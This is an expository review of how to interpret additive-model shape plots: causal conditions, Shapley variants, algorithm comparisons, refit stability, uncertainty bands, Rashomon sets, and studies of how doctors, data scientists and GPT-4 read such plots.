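Neither the original nor the refitted curve generally shows how the outcome would change if somebody changed the feature. According to Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie (2021), cited by Xin and colleagues, a partial dependence plot does show this if the other features in the model satisfy the back-door criterion, a rule from causal inference. The partial dependence plot of an additive model has the same shape as the feature's curve, so the condition applies to shape plots too, on the scale where the contributions add up.

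The back-door criterion requires that none of the other features be a consequence of the feature in question, and that together they block every route by which the feature and the outcome could be associated through the feature's own causes. If income affects both diet and heart disease, for example, a model meant to show the effect of diet needs to include income or something else that blocks this route. Showing the effect also requires a fitted function close to the true average outcome, and data with enough variation in the feature among otherwise similar cases.

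Accuracy on test data cannot show that the criterion holds. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute it, so the analyst needs outside knowledge of what causes what. In the perfect model x1 − x2, neither feature meets the criterion. The suppressor x2 fails because it causes x1, one of the other features, and x1 fails because the outcome causes it.

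Including a consequence of the feature can hide part of its effect. Suppose that salt intake x raises blood pressure m, and both raise a risk score y:

m = 2x + noise

y = x + m + noise

One more unit of salt raises y by 1 directly and by 2 through blood pressure, for a total of 3. The additive model of y has a slope of 1 for salt, because the salt curve shows how y changes when blood pressure stays the same. If salt acted only through blood pressure, the curve would be flat. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show this kind of direct effect, in which the other features keep their existing values. It proposes a separate plot for total effects, which uses a causal model to update the other features before computing the prediction.

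The blood-pressure curve in the same model has a slope of 1, which is the full effect of blood pressure on y. Salt affects both blood pressure and the risk score, so including it is correct for this curve. Two plots from one model can therefore need to be read differently, and an analyst who wants causal conclusions has to check the criterion separately for each feature.

A more serious error occurs when the model includes a consequence of both the feature and the outcome. Suppose body mass index b raises the severity of diabetes y, and both raise blood glucose g:

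y = 0.5·b + noise

g = y + b + noise

If both noises have a variance of 1, the best prediction of y from the two features is 0.5·g − 0.25·b. The true effect of body mass index is +0.5, but its line in the shape plot has a slope of −0.25. This is another case where one cause of a reading leaves less for the other to explain. At the same glucose level, a heavier patient probably has less severe diabetes, because the weight accounts for some of the glucose.

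The negative slope for body mass is correct and useful to a doctor making a diagnosis, but it has the wrong sign for a patient thinking about losing weight. Lowering body mass b by 1 lowers severity by 0.5 and glucose by 1.5. If the patient's glucose is then measured again, the prediction changes by −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which matches the change in severity. The error comes from reading the body-mass curve as if glucose would stay the same.

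Even a correct causal effect applies only while the surrounding conditions hold. For example, the asthma patients' low risk probably depended on their urgent treatment.

### Adding causal context to Shapley values

Martin and Haufe examine the same problem in Shapley values, using a simulated example with body mass index, blood glucose, average blood sugar and type 2 diabetes. They define the values in terms of the outcome itself, not the output of one trained model. The Shapley value of body mass index is then a weighted average of four comparisons. Each measures how much the expected outcome changes when one learns the index, having already known neither blood measurement (weight 1/3), only glucose (1/6), only average blood sugar (1/6) or both (1/3). When neither is known, a high index goes with a higher risk of diabetes. The comparisons that use the blood measurements outweigh this, so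 the plot shows a high index going with a lower risk.

Their proposal, the causal context Shapley value or cc-Shapley value, changes how the other features enter each comparison. Ordinary Shapley values of this kind use

E[y | xj, S] − E[y | S]

where S is the set of features already known. The new version uses

E[y | xj, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means that someone sets the features in S, so their usual causes no longer affect them. A glucose level set by an experimenter carries no information about diabetes or body weight, so it can't create a false link between them. The negative comparisons disappear, and a high index again goes with a higher risk. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate gets a value of zero, and glucose gets the credit for removing noise.

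The new values still do not measure the effect of changing a feature. The method intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is scoring. In this simulation, glucose gets a positive value because it helps detect diabetes, although changing someone's glucose level would not change whether they have the disease. Martin and Haufe chose this design deliberately. An earlier method, do-Shapley, intervenes on every feature and gives both glucose and carbohydrate a value of zero in the breakfast example because neither causes diabetes.

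The method requires a correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones and that the noise terms are independent, which Martin and Haufe admit is usually an oversimplification. In special cases an algorithm can find the graph from the data, and they used one in a test on 3,000 random linear systems with non-normal noise. When the context feature was mainly a common effect of the scored feature and the outcome, ordinary regression coefficients often differed greatly from those of a one-feature fit, while the method's coefficients stayed close to them.

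Agreement with the one-feature fit is a reasonable check in that test, but it also raises the question of what the cc-Shapley method adds. For body mass index, the cc-Shapley value equals the one-feature fit's value. The two differ for features like glucose, whose cc-Shapley value benefits from information about what else affects them. In a real data set of eight proteins, the cc-Shapley values for the protein PKC kept the slightly positive relation that PKC has with the target by itself, while its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. This fits the explanation from the causal graph, but there is no independent measure of PKC's importance to compare with either result.

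The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features, each feature has 512 possible sets of other features, and each set requires fitting two models. The values don't generally add up to the prediction, so someone with a trained additive model cannot use them in place of its curves to explain an individual decision.

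## Testing a reading with planted answers, other algorithms and refits

Deciding whether a curve shows a causal effect requires knowledge from outside the data. Testing whether the curve reflects a pattern in the data is easier, and the simplest test is to fit a second kind of additive model and compare the curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues compared nine additive algorithms in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), using ten classification data sets that ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card payments.

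Four algorithms had nearly the same accuracy, with average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. They were the explainable boosting machine (EBM), in the version that cycles through the features; the boosted-tree package XGBoost, limited to trees with one split so that it stays additive; splines; and the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which penalises differences between neighbouring heights and so produces flat stretches with occasional jumps. Boosted trees that could use interactions also reached 0.866.

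Some of the curves were much further apart. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, which cover 6,172 defendants in Florida, FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat, while the spline's rose steeply. Splines and FLAM both showed an effect of race, but a greedy version of the EBM, which at each step updates the feature that looks most useful, showed almost none. The algorithms' AUCs on COMPAS ranged from 0.742 to 0.745, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.015 between random splits, so accuracy is no basis for choosing among the plots.

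The race curve is probably flat because race has a modest influence in these data and is correlated with stronger features, so a greedy algorithm can put most of race's effect into those features' curves. Chang and colleagues don't claim to know which plot is right, but they recommend algorithms that spread effects over many features when the aim is to find bias. On census data about income, the greedy EBM's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for 271 people in the smallest racial category. In COMPAS it was 6% higher for Asian defendants and 2% lower for Native Americans, but those groups have only 31 and 11 members, so a few cases could have produced either figure. Most steps in the current default EBM are also greedy, so results for the older cycling version may not apply to it.

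Comparing against a second algorithm can reveal that part of a curve comes from how the first one fits data. The comparison can't show which of two conflicting curves is right, and it won't reveal an effect that both algorithms share.

### Two anomalies in intensive-care records

Chang and colleagues also modelled deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-II data. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM and FLAM curves both showed a sharp drop in risk at a value of 332. Staff usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The drop therefore marks low-risk patients whose ratio nobody measured. The spline could not bend sharply enough to follow the drop, which distorted its curve between 300 and 600 and made it underestimate the risk of patients in that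 range.

The second anomaly is in systolic blood pressure, where both kinds of boosted tree showed risk dipping near 175, 200 and 225. The spline and FLAM curves were smooth at these values. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, so that a patient just past a threshold does better than one just below it.

The evidence is better for the first explanation than for the second. Anyone with the records can check the first by counting the patients whose ratio is exactly the average. Checking the second would require data on who received which treatment, which Chang and colleagues don't report. Their next experiment also gives a reason to doubt the second explanation.

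### Outcomes generated from known curves

Nobody knows the true curves for real data, so Chang and colleagues made data with known curves. They kept the real patients' or customers' features, fitted an additive model to the real outcomes, and used that model's curves to generate new outcomes. These planted curves are the true ones for the new data. They then fitted each algorithm to the new outcomes and measured the average distance between its curves and the planted ones. The planted curves came from five kinds of model (EBM, XGBoost, FLAM, splines and logistic regression) fitted to each of six data sets, which gave 30 tests.

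Each algorithm was best at recovering curves of its own kind. Splines recovered planted spline curves well and FLAM's badly, and FLAM did the reverse. A planted test can therefore favour whichever algorithm the planted curves suit. To guard against this, Chang and colleagues took each algorithm's worst score over the five kinds of planted curve on each of the six data sets, and averaged the six scores.

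| Algorithm | Average AUC on ten real data sets | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| Greedy EBM | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

In each test, the algorithm closest to the planted curves gets a fidelity of 100, the furthest gets 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion. A fidelity of 53.8 therefore does not mean that 53.8% of the curve is right. If three algorithms have average errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30, they score 100, 90 and 0. Without the third, the second would drop to 0 even though its curves hadn't changed. The scores rank the algorithms against one another but don't measure how far off a curve is likely to be.

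The scores behind these averages also vary widely between data sets. The EBM scored 0 on the breast cancer data, where logistic regression scored highest. Splines scored 73 on MIMIC-II and 4 on the pneumonia data. Six data sets are too few to rank the algorithms reliably when the scores vary this much.

When the planted blood-pressure curve was a smooth one from a spline, both kinds of boosted tree still showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. In the real data, the same algorithms had shown dips at three places, including these two. The planted outcomes contained no sudden effect of treatment at these values, so the steps must have another cause, perhaps the way the measurements cluster or the small number of patients at such pressures. Doctors may still treat patients differently at 175 and 225, but the tree curves are weaker evidence of this than they first appear.

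Chang and colleagues also asked how often good accuracy goes with poor curves. For each of the 30 tests, they compared an algorithm's rank for AUC with its rank for fidelity, counting only the cases where the fidelity rank was worse. The average gap was 1.22 places for splines and 0.47 for the EBM. This comparison averages over all the tests instead of taking the worst. Also, three of the five sources of planted curves produce step functions, which disadvantages splines.

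They recommend tree-based models overall, based on the sum of ranks for six properties, including accuracy, the detection of anomalies and the tendency to use many features. On worst-case fidelity alone, the EBM ties with splines, behind XGBoost and FLAM. Someone who mainly wants to recover the curves could reasonably choose a different model from someone who wants to find errors in a database.

A planted test can show whether an algorithm smooths away a jump or adds a false one. Because the features are real, it can also show whether the algorithm moves an effect between correlated features. But it can't establish that the real outcome follows curves like the planted ones. All the planted models here were additive, so the test doesn't show whether curves fitted to data with strong interactions are accurate. Good results in the simulations of the explainable neural network and on the XAI-TRIS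 images likewise apply only to problems that resemble the planted ones.

### Different algorithms that agree

Di Cecco reports much closer agreement on the Californian house prices. He compared a neural additive model, backfitting with a small network for each feature, boosted one-split trees averaged over several resamples, and a single network from which he extracted one curve per feature. The curves for median income coincided over the whole range. Those for house age, latitude and longitude coincided wherever there were plenty of districts, including at the several peaks in the latitude and longitude curves. He concludes that the methods had found the same solution.

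The errors suggest that this claim is somewhat too strong. The three neural methods had mean squared errors of 0.376 to 0.388, and the trees had 0.338. An additive model's expected squared error equals the lowest possible additive error plus the model's mean squared distance from the best additive function. Apart from sampling error, each neural model must therefore be at least √(0.376 − 0.338), or about 0.19, away from that function. Prices are in units of $100,000, so the typical gap is at least $19,000, compared with a standard deviation of about $115,000 in the prices themselves. Di Cecco attributes the trees' advantage to their ability to follow sharp boundaries in the geography, so the methods agree on the broad shapes but not on those boundaries.

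This makes his result easier to reconcile with that of Chang and colleagues, whose most striking disagreements concerned narrow jumps and weak features. Median income has a strong effect on house prices that any competent method will find, whereas race in COMPAS has a modest effect, and a greedy algorithm can leave it out. A house price also carries more information than a yes or no, and there are 20,433 districts with eight features each. None of Di Cecco's methods has a penalty that flattens weak curves, as FLAM does. His detailed comparison of curves covers only one data set, so it shows that different algorithms can agree but not that they usually do.

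Both studies also tried fitting each feature separately and then combining the results. Di Cecco trained eight single-feature networks to predict the price and combined their outputs in a linear model, which gave an error of 0.499, hardly better than linear regression. Chang and colleagues tested a similar method that replaces each value with the average outcome of similar values, and its worst-case fidelity was 1.1. Separate fits count an effect once for every correlated feature that carries it. The agreement Di Cecco found is among methods that fit the curves jointly or adjust each one for the others.

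He cautions that with correlated features, part of such agreement comes from a shared preference for smooth curves. A preference for small coefficients can have the same effect. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, every model a·x1 + b·x2 with a + b = 2 fits perfectly, and the one with the smallest a² + b² has a = b = 1. If the outcome was generated from x1 alone, all algorithms that prefer small coefficients will agree on a slope of 1 for each feature, although the true slope of x2 is 0.

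Di Cecco also proposes the practical rule that if two additive methods disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one of them has not finished converging. His caution about strongly correlated features limits this rule, because with such features both methods may have converged fully to different models that fit equally well.

### New seeds and new samples

Refitting the same algorithm with a new random seed changes the starting weights but not the data, so a change in the curves shows that training hasn't settled on one answer. In the experiments of Siems and colleagues, for example, the latitude and longitude scores split into two clusters. Refitting on a resample, with cases drawn from the data at random with replacement, imitates collecting a new sample, so a change in the curves shows sensitivity to which cases were included. An ordinary spline fit with a fixed penalty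 usually has a single best solution and gives the same curves for every seed, but this agreement doesn't show how the fit would respond to new data.

Di Cecco reports a finding that changed when he added new seeds. He tested whether features with large interactions early in training keep them when a penalty pushes the network towards additivity. In one run on each of four data sets, the two seemed unrelated. In five runs on each, the rank correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.81 and averaged 0.25. The relation was weak, and it varied too much between runs for a single run to be reliable.

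Refits measure variation, but a method can make the same error every time. Suppose the outcome is x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A straight line cannot follow this curve, and the best-fitting one is flat. With 1,000 cases, the fitted slope will nearly always lie between −0.12 and 0.12, so x will seem hardly to matter in every refit, although the expected outcome rises by 1 between the middle of the range and either end.

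Chang and colleagues found a similar tension on real data. They trained each algorithm five times on random halves of the training data and separated the error of the averaged predictions from the variation around that average. XGBoost and FLAM had the lowest error after averaging but varied a lot from fit to fit, while splines and the EBM varied less but had more error. XGBoost and FLAM also came closest to the planted curves in the worst case, so someone who chose an algorithm for its stability would have rejected the two that recovered those curves best by that measure.

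### Retraining an insurance model

Insurers refit their pricing models regularly, and a customer or regulator may ask why a curve has changed. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose a measure of how far the curves move:

MSS = (1/N) · Σ over cases n · Σ over terms j of (new fj(xn,j) − old fj(xn,j))²

The terms include heat maps for pairs, and a term that only one of the models contains counts as zero in the other. The square root, RMSS, is on the scale of the sum, which is logarithmic here. Because the measure adds up contributions from each case and term, an analyst can see which curve changed and for which cases. Côté and Côté compare it with the average relative change in the predictions.

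They used three public car insurance data sets with 100,021 to 183,999 policyholders each. They imitated an update by training one model on a random part of the data and another on that part plus new cases, because the data have no dates. The table shows their results for the number of claims in the Belgian data set. Lower deviance is better.

| Model | Change in curves (RMSS) | Average change in predictions | Deviance |
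|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.021 | 1.7% | 0.5371 |
| Splines | 0.159 | 3.2% | 0.5368 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.108 | 6.1% | 0.5346 |
| XGBoost with interactions | not defined | 7.5% | 0.5327 |

The spline model's curves moved more than the EBM's, but its predictions moved about half as much. On another data set, the spline model had an RMSS of 4.2 for the number of claims, which on a log scale corresponds to a factor of more than 60, while its predictions changed by only 5% on average. Movements that large must either cancel one another within the sum or affect only a few policyholders, so monitoring the predictions alone would not have revealed them.

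In the Belgian data, most of the spline model's instability came from the right-hand end of one curve, vehicle age, where there are few cars. The EBM's instability was spread over vehicle age, latitude, longitude, the policyholder's age and several pairs, many of which only one of the two models had selected. Locating the instability helps a reader tell which parts of a plot would probably look the same next year.

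The straight-line model was the most stable but fitted worst, although the differences in deviance were under 1%. Its stability is not evidence that the true effects are straight lines, for the reason given in the x² example.

Some of the EBM's instability came from the settings. When the software retuned the model for the update, it raised the maximum number of bins per feature from 32 to 1,024. Keeping the old settings cut the RMSS from 0.108 to 0.072, and also keeping the same pairs cut it to 0.060. Anyone comparing two versions of a plot should check whether the settings changed before looking for a change in the customers.

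Côté and Côté also tried starting the new model from the old one's predictions and fitting only what was left over. This at least halved the EBM's RMSS in eight of nine comparisons and usually raised deviance by less than 1%. The method is sensible for an insurer that wants to avoid sudden price changes, but it makes stability useless as a test because the new curves resemble the old ones by design. If the first fit gave an effect to the wrong one of two correlated features, the next fit will start from the same mistake.

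The simulated update is a limited test. Because the split is random, both models were trained on cases from the same population, so the results don't show how the curves respond when driving habits or prices change. About 70% of the second model's training cases had also trained the first, so two models fitted to separate samples would probably differ more.

### Bands around a curve

A band tries to show the variation between refits on a single plot. For splines, the calculation is fairly direct. A spline curve is a weighted sum of fixed bumps, and the fitting determines the weights. A Laplace approximation treats the weights as normally distributed around their best values, with a spread that depends on how quickly the fit worsens as they move. The curve's height at a point x is then approximately normal too, which gives the 95% band

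f(x) ± 1.96 · √( b(x)ᵀ · S · b(x) )

where b(x) lists the heights of the bumps at x and S contains the variances and covariances of the weights. *Laplace approximation for fast Bayesian inference in generalized additive models* (2020) computes such intervals over a fine grid of points, using a mixture of several normal distributions instead of one.

These bands are pointwise, so each interval applies to a single value of x. If a curve had 20 stretches with independent errors, all 20 of the 95% intervals would contain the truth only 36% of the time. So when a reader picks out the most surprising bump on a plot and the band there excludes zero, the evidence for the bump is weaker than the 95% suggests.

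For neural additive models, *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) applies a Laplace approximation to the networks to get a band for each feature. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses a block-diagonal approximation, which ignores how errors in one feature's network are related to errors in another's. This omission is serious when features are correlated, because the band can be narrow where the division between two curves is least certain. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.99, each slope had a standard error of 0.22, but ignoring the link between the slopes reduces it to 0.03. The smaller figure describes how far one slope could move if the other stayed fixed, whereas in these data a rise in one slope can be offset by a fall in the other.

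*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) trains several networks and combines two sources of uncertainty. The first comes from a Laplace approximation for the last layer of each network, which treats the earlier layers as fixed. The second is the variation between the networks, which can capture some of the uncertainty the first misses because each network learns its own earlier layers. The paper also uses simulated data with planted answers to check whether its intervals contain the truth as often as they should. More papers should do this.

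*EVINAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty without refits or sampling. The model predicts four numbers for each case and uses them to compute the expected outcome, the noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and the uncertainty about the prediction itself (epistemic uncertainty). Epistemic uncertainty is 1/√v, where v works like an amount of evidence. The model computes v as a constant plus a positive amount from each feature, which shows what each feature contributes.

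In one synthetic test, Schleibaum and colleagues trained the model on two features between −3 and 3 and tested it between −4 and 4. The epistemic uncertainty was low in the middle and rose towards the edges, as it should. On 24 real regression data sets, the model ranked behind an additive model that estimates only the noise, on both measures of how well the predicted distributions matched the outcomes. Those measures assess whole predictions, so they don't show whether the uncertainty about individual curves is right. Schleibaum and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that evidential methods in general don't measure epistemic uncertainty reliably.

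The additive form of v creates a further problem that follows from the formula. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, so that there are cases at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but none at (0, 1) or (1, 0). Because v is a sum of one-feature amounts,

v(0, 1) + v(1, 0) = v(0, 0) + v(1, 1)

The average evidence at the two unseen points must equal the average at the two observed ones. The model can detect an unusual value of one feature, but it can't rate both unseen combinations, where models with different curves disagree, as less familiar than the observed ones.

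If the method works properly, all these bands widen where data are thin, which can keep a reader from interpreting a swing based on three patients. None of them covers errors caused by the form of the model. In the x² example, the band around the flat line would be narrow and would exclude the true curve over most of the range.

### The set of nearly best models

A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose loss is below some threshold, for example at most 1% above the minimum. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate this set for classification models whose curves are steps. With the positions of the steps fixed, a model is just a list of heights. The loss has a single lowest point and rises smoothly around it, roughly like a bowl, so the models below the threshold fill a region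 close to an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere with one dimension per height):

(w − c)ᵀ · Q · (w − c) ≤ 1

Here w is the list of heights, c is the centre, and the matrix Q determines the ellipsoid's size and shape. The method starts from the curvature of the loss at its minimum, then adjusts c and Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it below the threshold. Requiring neighbouring heights to be equal gives models with fewer steps. These models lie on a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and the slice is also an ellipsoid. Computing a slice took less than a thousandth of a second, while fitting a new ellipsoid took 300 to 1,100 seconds.

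The ellipsoid is more informative than separate bands when two features are correlated. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their effects are straight lines, and the threshold allows the mean squared error to rise by 0.01. Each slope can then differ from its best value by up to 0.23. Two separate bands of ±0.23 would suggest that both slopes might be 0.23 too low at once, but that change would raise the error by 0.20, twenty times the allowance. The ellipsoid shows that if one slope goes up, the other has to come down, which bands on separate plots can't show.

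The set of nearly best models can also be used to check what the data permit. In data on diabetes, Zhong and colleagues computed the lowest and highest importance each feature could have in any model in the set. Glucose had the largest minimum, and every nearly best model had to use it. The curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60, so they searched for a nearly best model whose curve only falls, and found one in 0.04 seconds. When they asked for particular ways of removing the jump, the nearest model in the set still had a small step there. A user who wants to edit a curve can check this way how much of the edit is compatible with the chosen accuracy.

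Refits on resampled data approximated the set less accurately. Zhong and colleagues fitted logistic regressions and EBMs to many subsamples and drew an ellipsoid around the resulting models. At equal volume, a smaller share of the models inside this ellipsoid were below the loss threshold. The refits can be too similar to one another because each is optimized for its own sample, with no search for the most different model that is nearly as good.

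They also examined the PF ratio in MIMIC-II, where their curve had a deep dip near 330. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. That bin holds 0.012% of the cases, or about three of 24,508 patients. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation for a drop at almost the same value, since filling in missing values with the average should have put many patients there. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, or the dip may lie in a nearly empty bin beside the average. A count of patients on each side of 332 would help to settle this, but until then the two algorithms' drops may have different causes despite appearing in the same place.

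The figure of 7,012 is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not a 70% probability that the dip is real. It depends on the threshold, which the analyst chooses. A fixed percentage threshold is also looser on larger data sets. If the average loss is 0.3, a rise of 1% is 0.003 per case. With 500 cases this adds up to 1.5 units of log-likelihood, less than the 1.9 at which an ordinary 95% interval for one coefficient ends. With 24,508 cases it adds up to 74 units, so the set includes models that an ordinary statistical test would reject. On a large data set, a feature that varies across the Rashomon set may therefore still be well determined by the data. The set shows how much models can vary if their loss is allowed to rise by up to 1%.

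A reading shared by every model in the set can also be wrong, because the models all have the same form. In the earlier example with two opposite waves, any additive model within 1% of the lowest mean squared error has a curve for x1 with a root mean square of at most 0.07, while the waves have a height of 1. All the nearly best models would show little effect of x1 and miss the waves.

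## How well people read the plots

People can misread a plot even when it describes the model exactly. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* that earlier studies had shown that users can interpret standard additive models. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) objected in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* that nobody had tested whether people can interpret the version with pair terms. They considered this lack of testing unacceptable for a model meant for clinical use.

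Someone who can read a height off a plotted curve may not be able to add up the heights to get a prediction, notice that a bump comes from a fault in the data, or avoid concluding that changing the feature would change the outcome. Experiments have tested how well people read heights and notice faults, but researchers have mostly assumed that readers can add up heights and avoid causal conclusions.

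### Noticing a fault

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six saw the shape plots of an explainable boosting machine, and five saw Shapley plots of ordinary boosted trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked about each affected feature. They gave participants credit for showing any confusion or suspicion, or for wanting to test further.

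| Planted fault | Who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary categories | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the questions pointed them to the right features. They did better on two questions that hardly depend on the plots, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work today. The replaced ages produced a spike at 38 in the predictions. One participant saw it, couldn't say why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

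Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw bar charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, while the shape plots were unchanged. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, and the effect was stronger for the additive model than for Shapley plots. But they were no more likely to mention a suspicion, and they rated the model as equally ready for deployment. Across all versions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model highly for readiness. Those with more experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings.

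Some participants in the first study trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Doctors looking at a medical model have an advantage because they know roughly what the curves should look like. Hegselmann and colleagues recruited twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department of a German university hospital to review a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Each doctor saw four of the model's curves and four of its heat maps, and had to decide which ones to keep in the model. A team of medical and machine-learning researchers had chosen half of these plots because they contradicted medical knowledge.

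The doctors hardly agreed on which plots to reject. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.01. If every doctor had rejected the four suspect plots and kept the rest, alpha would have been 1. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards. Some doctors kept most of the plots and would have treated the output with caution, while others accepted only what matched their knowledge. So the doctors may well have seen the contradictions. But if experts are supposed to make a model safe by deleting bad curves, the result depends heavily on which expert deletes them.

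### Reading heights and recomputing predictions

The same doctors were good at the narrower task of reading values off the plots. They had watched a ten-minute video and could point at a curve on the screen to see its value. They correctly answered 91% of questions that asked for the risk at a given input or the input for a given risk. They also correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 goes with a lower risk than a rate of 30. Guessing would get half of these right, so if the doctors either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about two-thirds of them. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain".

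People can read a height on a plot correctly without knowing what it measures. The questionnaire gives the unit of risk as "log10-odds", but the paper converts the model's intercept of −2.48 to a probability of 7.7%, which is right for natural logarithms; with base-10 logarithms it would be 0.3%. The label is probably a mistake, and the doctors could answer every question without knowing which base was used.

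Kaur and colleagues tested this understanding by asking survey participants to describe the axes. For the vertical axis of the shape plots and Shapley dependence plots, 1.9% gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% only repeated the axis title, and 47.6% got it wrong, often by mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the actual outcome. The marking was strict, since someone who repeated the title may have understood more. On four multiple-choice questions about the charts, people with the additive model did better than people with Shapley plots. The two groups were looking at different underlying models, so the result compares two software packages as much as two kinds of plot.

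Hegselmann and colleagues were surprised to find no large difference between curves and heat maps. Other studies suggest that interactions are harder to read. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool for displaying interactions. All the participants were experienced in machine learning, but they all struggled with the display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. Participants in the bicycle-hire study also did poorly with heat maps, perhaps because there were seven for the hour of day, whereas the doctors looked at one at a time.

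Neither the doctors nor the data scientists had to recompute a prediction. Anyone who mistakes the height of one curve for the prediction itself, as many in the survey seem to have done, would recompute it incorrectly. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to simulate a model with few features. In the same experiment, showing people too much of a model's workings could make them follow it when it was wrong.

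Readers also need to know where a curve has little data behind it. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends putting a chart of the feature's distribution under each partial dependence plot. One expert interviewed for the paper expected to trust the curve less where data was sparse, but two others warned that users who don't know enough about AI might struggle to connect the two charts. These are opinions, and Hegselmann and colleagues left such charts out of their test to keep it simple.

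### Choosing curves to suit the reader

Since many curves fit about equally well, a developer could pick the ones that people find easiest to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading 144 shape plots, on a scale from 1 to 9. The plots had no feature names or other context. The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs:

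effort = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + kinks)

In one example, three kinds of additive model gave curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature, and the formula predicts effort ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1 for them. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in the plots' average ratings, but individual readers' ratings vary more than the averages. In a preliminary analysis, more people also made mistakes when reading values from the plots with higher predicted effort.

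The 57 participants were a selected group. Kruschel and colleagues recruited 83 people, gave them a basic five-question line-graph test before showing them any shape plots, and excluded the 26 (nearly a third) who made at least one mistake.

Minimising kinks would make the plots easier to read, but it could also remove real features of the data, just as the smooth spline curve removed the drop in the PF ratio.

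Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, used people's preferences to choose a model for them. They trained 92 explainable boosting machines on bicycle-hire data. The models had similar accuracy but differed in their features, number of heat maps and level of detail. Of 108 people with management experience, 53 rated a series of these models for helpfulness while software searched for the one that suited each person best. The other 55 got a model at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for the managers of a fictional hire company.

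The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign of distinct individual needs. But if the software had picked a model for each person at random, about 40 different models would be expected, so this number alone is weak evidence. They also report that individual users rated particular settings consistently, but by their measure, someone who liked every model would also count as consistent.

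Personalisation made no significant difference to the insights, which scored 1.82 out of 6 on average with a personalised model and 1.88 without. Insights scored higher for being specific, using the business context and combining several variables, but they were not scored on whether they were true. Most insights simply described the plots, so the task may have been too easy to show a benefit.

How much people like a plot is a poor measure of how well they read it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people's confidence in their understanding had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Even so, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), in which ten novices and ten experts interpreted partial dependence plots, aimed to assess usability and satisfaction.

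Choosing curves by preference creates another problem when the reader is an expert. Searching for a blood-pressure curve without a jump, as Zhong and colleagues did, can help build a sensible model. But if a curve chosen this way agrees with the user's medical knowledge, the agreement isn't evidence for the curve or the knowledge, because the user asked for a curve that agreed.

### Language models as readers

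In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues converted the curves of explainable boosting machines to text and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. They tested basic reading skills on 31 curves from six data sets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves, which only rise or only fall, but misclassified 9 of 50 other curves as monotone. Most of those nine were nearly monotone. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

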